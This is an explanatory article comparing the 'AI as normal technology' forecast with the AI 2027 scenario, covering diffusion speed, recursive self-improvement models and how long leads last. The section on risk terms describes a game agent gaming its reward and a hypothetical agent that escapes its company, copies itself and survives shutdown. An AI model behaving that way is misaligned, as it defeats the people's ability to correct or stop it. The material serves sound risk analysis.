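# Forecasts of AI as a Normal Technology, with Many Actors and Modest Catastrophic Risk

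## What the normal-technology forecast claims

The normal-technology forecast is that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy and society over decades, through ordinary adoption by firms, public bodies and individuals, while people and institutions keep control of it. Its proponents compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they spread through most of the economy and change how people organise work. They expect AI to have large effects and do real harm, mostly of the kinds that earlier technologies brought, such as accidents, crime and inequality. They consider a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control much less likely.

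Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the view its name in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue against what they call the superintelligence worldview, whose adherents see AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and potentially far more capable than people.

The main contrasting forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in the same month. In it, AI systems take over AI research, capabilities rise very fast, and the United States and China race each other. According to the commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, as part of this race the two countries set up special economic zones where AI meets fewer of the usual obstacles to adoption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting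 and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call *AI 2027* the most detailed public account of the view that scaling up current methods could bring human-level general AI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to make three claims. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does little to explain its effects on society. They predict that transformative effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will stay in charge even of AI far more advanced than today's, with a growing share of human work spent telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They recommend that people keep AI a tool under their control, which they think requires neither drastic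 policy nor a technical breakthrough.

The forecast is harder to grade because it is both a prediction and a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society, so part of what they predict depends on people making sensible choices. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they allow that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If institutions neglected their safeguards and lost control of AI, the prediction would have failed, but a defender could still reply that nobody had followed the prescription.

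The word "normal" has caused much confusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of the blame. They did not mean mundane or predictable, and they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They point out that AI's social effects have already surprised people. Few observers foresaw how many users would take chatbots as companions, or the episodes of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter and agree too readily, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

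Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion in 2026, objected that a change on the scale of electricity still sounds abnormal. Narayanan's answer was mostly about time. If the change takes decades, governments can respond with ordinary measures, such as helping people learn new skills and find jobs. If it takes a year or two, those measures are too slow, and governments can only prepare for mass joblessness. "Normal" therefore describes how societies can adapt to the change, which may still be very large.

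### The chain from capability to impact

In the guide Narayanan and Kapoor boil the thesis down to a claim about cause and effect. A long chain of steps separates an increase in what AI can do from any effect on society, and both benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank that shares the essay's title, gives an example for each step:

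- Researchers develop a method with new capabilities, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.
- Companies turn the capability into a product, such as an AI code editor.
- Early adopters start to use it, for instance individuals who build simple apps with AI.
- People and organisations adapt around it. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation; elsewhere he and Kapoor mention changes to the structure of firms, to laws and to social norms.

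"AI as Normal Technology" uses "diffusion" to mean the social process by which use of a technology spreads and deepens. It argues that releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people is only one step in this process, because the later steps have their own speed limits.

Somebody can intervene at each step. A manager can refuse to buy, a regulator can set conditions, and a court can assign liability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can worry less about how fast capabilities improve and should focus on deployment. They also conclude that news about capabilities should not much change anyone's confidence in their view. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they had never argued that capabilities would stop improving. They write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow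 should not make anyone more sceptical of their view either.

They extend the argument even to AI that improves its own design, reasoning that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. But they admit in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. News of at least this one capability would therefore bear on their forecast.

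The forecast depends most on the claim that risks arise at deployment. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before they are in wide use. They also describe a possible future in which AI speeds up AI research inside a laboratory while the outside economy barely changes, so outsiders see little until the laboratory decides to release something. Narayanan and Kapoor could keep the wording of their claim by counting a laboratory's use of its own systems as deployment. But customers, regulators and courts would have few chances to intervene in that kind of deployment, which is the kind that most worries the forecast's critics.

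Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core claim as very weak, close to a tautology for readers who already share it. They build a stronger forecast on it, with two halves that rest on largely different arguments. The economic half is that better capabilities alone will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety half is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system act as its developer or user intends, and that such control is not especially hard. They say a reader can coherently accept one half and doubt the other.

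The remark about two halves fits poorly with a warning in the same guide that combining the normal-technology view with that of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency, and that if the normal-technology view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. The remark seems sounder than the warning. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms would be good evidence for the economic half, but it would show very little about whether a developer can control its most capable system.

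### What the forecast leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, and they decline on principle to assign probabilities to it or to the alternatives. The world they describe has far more advanced AI than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. In the essay they compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like but could not have predicted electricity or computers. When people from the *AI 2027* camp ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to write a scenario when asked about 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only within that camp's worldview.

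"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis because military AI involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The paper acknowledges that military AI is an area of concern.

These limits matter to anyone who reads the forecast as reassurance. A median does not show how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes would be. The forecast also leaves out the armed forces, which have strong reasons to compete and whose purposes include deliberate harm. It covers civilian AI, up to a horizon that Narayanan and Kapoor do not date.

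### One power, two or many

Forecasters also sort AI futures by how many actors hold decisive power. In a unipolar future, one actor is far enough ahead to dictate to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the complete form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI system or a democratic world government. In a bipolar future, two actors, such as the United States and China, hold advanced AI and check each other. In a multipolar future, many actors hold it and none can dictate to the rest.

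Narayanan and Kapoor use none of these terms in the essay, but "multipolar" describes their view fairly well. They place control with people and organisations generally, reject the idea of a "fast takeoff" in which AI capabilities grow too quickly for anyone to respond, and think the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not treat divided power as guaranteed. It lists the concentration of power among the harms that AI may bring, and it recommends that governments promote competition between AI developers and spread oversight over several regulators. Multipolarity is therefore partly a forecast and partly a goal for policy. The many actors it forecasts are people and organisations that use AI. A future in which many independent AI systems bargained among themselves while people looked on would also be multipolar, but it would not be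 normal in the paper's sense.

### Accident, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Much of the dispute over catastrophic risk depends on four terms that are easy to confuse. One is accident, which means unintended harm from an AI system's failure or error. For example, New York City released a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, and it told businesses to break the law. Another is misuse, which means harm that a person or group causes on purpose with AI's help, as when a criminal has a language model write personalised emails to trick employees into giving up their passwords.

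Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody involved means any harm, but the system follows a design or instructions that failed to capture what people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Because developers train modern AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, it can be hard to tell whether a harmful action was an accident caused by a malfunction or the pursuit of a badly specified goal.

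Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that hold significant power. In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes from the company running it, copies itself onto other computers, takes over important services and survives every attempt to shut it down. Accident, misuse and misalignment are ways for harm to begin, and any of them could lead to loss of control.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists five risks: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and systemic harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust. It treats loss of control as the end of a causal sequence in which capabilities grow, AI systems gain power as a result, and people lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they disagree with adherents of the superintelligence worldview about where to break the sequence.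 Those adherents doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from accumulating power. They also argue that if AI is normal technology, the systemic harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones. They think the systemic harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though writers of gradual-failure stories disagree.

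### Who else holds a similar view

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, take their historical pattern from economists of technology, in particular Paul A. David, who showed in 1990 that the productivity gains from electrification took decades to arrive. David was writing about electricity and computers, so his work supports the analogy, but he is not one of the forecasters. Economists who study AI's effect on work today tend, if anything, to expect less change than Narayanan and Kapoor, who place their own expectations towards the higher end of the economists' range.

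The political scientist Jeffrey Ding directly influenced their framework. According to Sarma and colleagues, his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that past technological revolutions favoured the country that could spread a new technology broadly through its economy, which was not necessarily the country that pioneered it. Ding shares their emphasis on diffusion, but he writes about the balance of power between states, a separate question from whether people keep control of AI.

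The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more closely connected to the safety half of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor cite two of his 2024 articles, including *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, and thank him for comments on a draft.

The RAND review contains the most general version of the forecast's economic half. Sarma and colleagues describe a "slow diffusion" position that regulation, liability, reorganisation, infrastructure and public resistance will delay AI's effects however capable it becomes. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which Sarma and colleagues then checked and revised. They call people who hold this position "economic skeptics" and cite Narayanan and Kapoor among its sources, but the group is broader than those two. An economic skeptic may expect human-level AI within a few years and still put the economic transformation in the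 2040s or later, and need not think that such AI would be easy to control. Sarma and colleagues take no side. They note that the historical lags may not carry over, because software spreads almost instantly and sufficiently capable systems might help to deploy themselves.

In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan says many of his critics might accept his timescale but still expect a much deeper transformation in the end, such as one where companies built around AI no longer need human judgement where today's firms do.

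Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the median outcome but takes a darker view of the risk. He expects institutions to absorb AI as they absorbed industrialisation and the internet, and he calls its median effects predictable. But he also likens AI to nuclear technology, with a small chance of irreversible, catastrophic failure, so he calls for export controls on sensitive capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor class such controls as nonproliferation and reject them. Makrehchi also expects a few dominant companies to capture most of the value, even as nearly everyone comes to use AI.

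## Why AI is expected to spread over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread because each of the four stages from capability to impact has its own delays, so faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only the start of the process. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan also pairs each stage with the evidence that can be used to track it, which is useful because people who disagree about how fast AI is spreading often cite evidence from different stages.

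| Stage | What tracks it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is costly |
| Products | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with a tool | Reliability lags behind capability; products have to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn; in some uses errors are dangerous |
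| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganise; laws and norms have to change |

### Methods and products

The limits on methods are the weakest part of the case, but the argument does not depend on them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about methods is herding. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the last ten years. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. These problems have not visibly slowed the rise in test scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

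An AI model that scores well on tests is not necessarily a useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and practising lawyers do much else. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They make the same criticism of forecasts, such as one on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters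 gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

Narayanan and his colleagues have since tried to measure reliability, one of the things that benchmark scores leave out. An agent that scores 70 per cent might succeed every time on 70 per cent of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A firm can hand over the tasks that the first kind of agent handles well, but it has to check everything the second kind does. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes the results. His team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They measured whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures,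 and fails in ways that people can repair. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This evidence comes from the forecast's own proponents and from only two benchmarks. It is at least compatible with data from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. That pattern partly reflects limited capability, which is improving in newer models.

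Products also improve through use, but slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated trials. Better software lets a company drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which it uses to improve the software again. But each round puts people at risk, so companies could expand testing only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI agents to face a milder version of this problem in offices. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an agent has to learn it on the job, and privacy concerns may stop it from using what it learned at other organisations.

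*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, disputes the driving example. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the project, which also published *AI 2027*, note that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so nothing about driving itself requires two decades. They blame the large amount of data that current systems need, and they see no reason why future systems should need as much. This is a fair point, but learning is only part of the delay. A company also has to show regulators and passengers that its car is safe. Rare accidents show up only over a great many miles, so even a car that learned as quickly as a teenager would need a long driving record.

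### Early adoption

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict it. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That information is an excellent clue in old records, but it comes too late to help on a ward because the doctor who wrote the prescription already suspects sepsis.

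Narayanan and Kapoor argue that errors are hard to catch in complex models, so institutions adopt these models slowly when lives are at stake. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables, and they found none that used a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar caution wherever errors have grave consequences, partly because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce it.

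Elsewhere the limit is mostly habit. In August 2024, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is between 12 and 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The estimated effect on labour productivity follows if AI makes each assisted hour about 25 per cent more productive:

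- Low estimate: 0.5 per cent of hours × 0.25 = 0.125 percentage points.
- High estimate: 3.5 per cent of hours × 0.25 = 0.875 percentage points.

These are one-off rises in the level of productivity, and they depend on workers turning the time they save into output. The total can grow if people use AI for more of their work hours or gain more from each hour of use. If the gain per assisted hour stayed at 25 per cent, AI would have to assist with 40 per cent of all work hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent.

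The same survey became known for showing that generative AI reached 40 per cent of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers by some measures.

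### Adaptation

The forecast that AI will take decades to spread depends most on the last stage, and the main precedent for it is the electrification of factories. In an old factory, one large steam engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else in place, and gained little. In Paul David's account, the benefits took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Because electricity could be delivered separately to each machine, owners could arrange the whole building around the production line, but they had to learn how to do this. They also had to hire and train workers differently, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy, and it took trial and error across many industries to develop methods of controlling production.

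In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan compares those owners to companies that hope to use AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers. He thinks adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early, and he expects it to take a couple of decades. If he is right that it has not started, nobody can measure its speed yet, so the forecast's most important number, the couple of decades, comes from analogy.

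The analogy holds for delays caused by people and institutions, but less well for those caused by equipment. Factory owners had to abandon buildings and machines that still worked, whereas most offices already have the computers that AI runs on. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more recent example of institutional delay in air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from not modernising is obvious. They also argue that AI enters an economy that is already highly automated and regulated. Earlier technologies have sped up much of what was easy to speed up, so the tasks AI takes over are often not the ones that limit how fast work gets done.

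### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release, and a widely shared chart showed that Netflix and Facebook had grown much more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the chart reflects people trying ChatGPT out of curiosity, and that the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later. That slowdown was a poor guide to later growth, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

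The forecast of slow spread is better supported by how people use AI products. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. People were ignoring a better tool they already had, as the forecast would predict. Then GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This one change to the product removed much of the barrier without any effort from users.

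Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is very capable at it, engineers adopted AI quickly, and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote about eight times as many lines of code but published only 30 per cent more releases. To explain the gap, they divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for, and argue that AI has shortened only the second part.

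Their explanation is arithmetically plausible. Narayanan puts execution at perhaps a third of the work. If that third becomes eight times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes about 71 per cent of the original time, which allows roughly 40 per cent more output. Even instant coding would allow only 50 per cent more. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. An increase of 30 per cent is close to what the law predicts.

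The study is a limited measure of economic value, because extra lines of code may be padding and releases vary in size. It also doesn't show whether the other two thirds will stay slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say they will, because once AI can make a decision well, rivals can use AI for it too, and the advantage moves to harder decisions that people still make. They also say that teams must answer for what they ship, and that society can insist on this even if it is no longer technically necessary. The accountability argument is partly a recommendation. A company that trusted AI to test and maintain its software would avoid this limit on its speed, but would take on the risk itself.

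AI may already be affecting hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The economists' method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the apparent slowdown may be engineers starting their own businesses.

The effect is harder to find in the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These are firms' own estimates, and executives may overlook small gains or expect too much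 of tools they have just bought.

Forecasts of growth have been modest too. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He made that estimate before coding agents were in wide use. The executives expect a larger gain of 1.4 per cent over three years, although they were asked about a different measure of productivity. Their forecast still amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, far from an economic transformation.

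AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and its economic effects, at least when surveyed about the two separately. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap suggests slow diffusion, but such estimates are unstable. The forecast for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

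### The case for fast and reckless adoption

Alexander and his colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of these steps. The AI Futures Project reply cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week. Most such use bypasses the institutions whose caution is expected to slow AI's spread.

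Alexander and his colleagues also give an example of reckless adoption. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse. The company took it down briefly and brought it back, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. Alexander and his colleagues conclude that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, however long the careful ones wait.

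Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment differs from diffusion, because a product's release does not show how many people use it, for how long or for what. In their own medical example, the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

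Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI's arrival feels different from the internet's, and they now think they were wrong to dismiss the feeling as bias. In the 1990s, people waited for prices to fall and learned the internet gradually, often at work or at a friend's house. With AI, each new capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They say people mostly decide against it, but having to decide makes the change feel much faster than it is.

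The two medical figures are so far apart that the surveys must have asked about different things or different doctors. Neither measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which would be the most useful thing to know. More generally, Alexander's side counts the people who use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at hours of use and their results. Hours and results are clearly better evidence about economic growth, since a worker who opens a chatbot once a week barely affects output.

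Hours of use can be a misleading measure of AI's risk. Alexander and his colleagues note that Amazon has changed retailing even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. They also suspect that somebody in the US government used a chatbot to work out the tariffs of April 2025, because popular models produced much the same odd formula when asked. The government denies it. If the suspicion is correct, a single session affected world trade but would hardly register in a survey of work hours. A careless official or a determined attacker can do great harm with AI long before the typical firm has reorganised to use it.

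The scenario in *AI 2027* also requires adoption only by the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Evidence about hospitals and law firms has little bearing on those three, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave the armed forces out of their analysis.

### Whether self-improving AI would remove the barriers

AI laboratories face the fewest barriers to adopting AI, because they are lightly regulated and know the technology better than anyone. In 2025 Alexander and his colleagues predicted that recursive self-improvement would begin in the laboratories within two to ten years. They think the resulting systems could remove barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the change would be continuous, but point out that continuous change can still be extremely fast.

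Narayanan and Kapoor think the barriers would remain because they lie outside the AI system. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. An AI system that "built its successor" might only have tried many small changes to a model and kept those that worked, which older software could already do, or it might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community, a vastly greater achievement. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with speed and efficiency, because a computer can check the results. He expects much less progress on creativity, which is hard even to test.

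His main example of an outside barrier is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. This example is convincing because better software can't make a disease progress faster. His argument is less convincing for some other barriers, such as connecting AI to a firm's old computer systems or collecting the unwritten knowledge of a profession, because much of that is skilled work and a sufficiently capable AI could do some of it. Legal barriers last as long as legislators want them to, which depends on politics and on whether competitors abroad keep similar rules.

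The AI companies' own figures for 2026 show that AI is doing much more of AI research. Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or over 90 per cent, according to the headline in The Decoder. Cunningham and colleagues add that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

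None of these figures measures progress in research. The GitHub developers also wrote about eight times as much code, but made only 30 per cent more releases. OpenAI's figure measures an input, which probably started from a very low level. Anthropic has also run into Amdahl's law, and its bottleneck is now human review of the code Claude writes. In The Decoder's account, Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes small companies enormously productive while people keep directing it, or AI improves itself without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. That would fit the normal-technology forecast's claim that people will stay in control, but probably not its claim that change will be slow.

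Narayanan's team ran a more direct test by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers had already solved in a paper not yet public. The agents could not look up the answer, and the researchers, who had thought about the problem for months, could judge the result. AI as Normal Technology published the early evidence in August 2026 as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The evidence comes from only two case studies, and newer models may do better.

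Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. In their simplest calibrated model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given capability requires, with the growth of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1.
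- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At that rate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- The response of research to capability is how much more productive AI research becomes when the index rises by one point.

Since the first two multiply to 6.5, the third has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point, for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. At that level, AI helps to improve AI, but the effect fades unless people keep adding other inputs. They say the response has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

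This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but only narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year across all parts of AI development. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. OpenAI's hundredfold increase, however, suggests that research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The laboratories could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own models.

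It might also be hard to notice that the threshold had been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model that uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder, and when it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. In this model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and AI development can also move fast for other reasons while the number stays below 1, so the speed of new releases is a poor warning sign.

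AI research could speed up dramatically while AI still took decades to spread through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. Current use makes this plausible, since Anthropic finds that people still use Claude mostly for a limited set of tasks, many of them in coding.

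The pace of AI development depends partly on how quickly customers adopt AI. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the computing power needed to build still better ones. Slow adoption would reduce that revenue and should therefore slow progress in the laboratory as well. So far, investors have made up much of the shortfall by funding most of the laboratories' spending.

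## Why power is expected to stay divided among many actors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect many actors to hold advanced AI. They argue that the knowledge is shared, costs are falling, leads are short, and a lead is worth little until people use the model. If hospitals, banks and ministries take decades to reorganise around AI, a laboratory that pulls ahead has little chance to turn its lead into lasting power before rivals offer a model just as good.

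### From shared knowledge to many actors

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, since many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. The laboratories that publish less also keep pace with one another. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay on the business of AI, note that the main advances in method have spread through the industry in near-lockstep. (Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow at Princeton, is no relation to Kapoor.)

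Openness is limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves saw signs in 2025 that companies were sharing less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the full recipe for its training data.

Training costs fall because better algorithms need less computing power and because hardware gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to an estimate that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch's figures took about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5.

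Some of that saving may come from copying. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly "distilling" American models, or training new models on their answers. To the extent that followers work this way, their low costs depend on someone else paying to develop more advanced models.

The forecast also claims that leads in AI are short. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require fissile material, such as enriched uranium, that is hard to obtain, and they see no such physical bottleneck in AI.

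Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and a better model changes nothing until somebody uses it. Suppose a company always stays four months ahead of its rivals, while an industry needs ten years to reorganise around AI. At any point in those ten years, a firm in that industry can buy a rival's model that is only four months behind, and the difference will rarely matter while the firm is still rewriting its procedures.

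It matters much more to an attacker, who does not have to wait for any organisation to change, or to a government that is a few months ahead in breaking into computers.

### How long a lead lasts

Most measurements of the lead compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models are the stricter test of whether power disperses, because developers can't withdraw them after release or cut off users.

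Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, a generous test for open models. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

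Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction in full to Epoch's estimate would bring the lag closer to eight months. The correction may be too large, because some private testers may have run the open models through outside hosts that degrade their performance.

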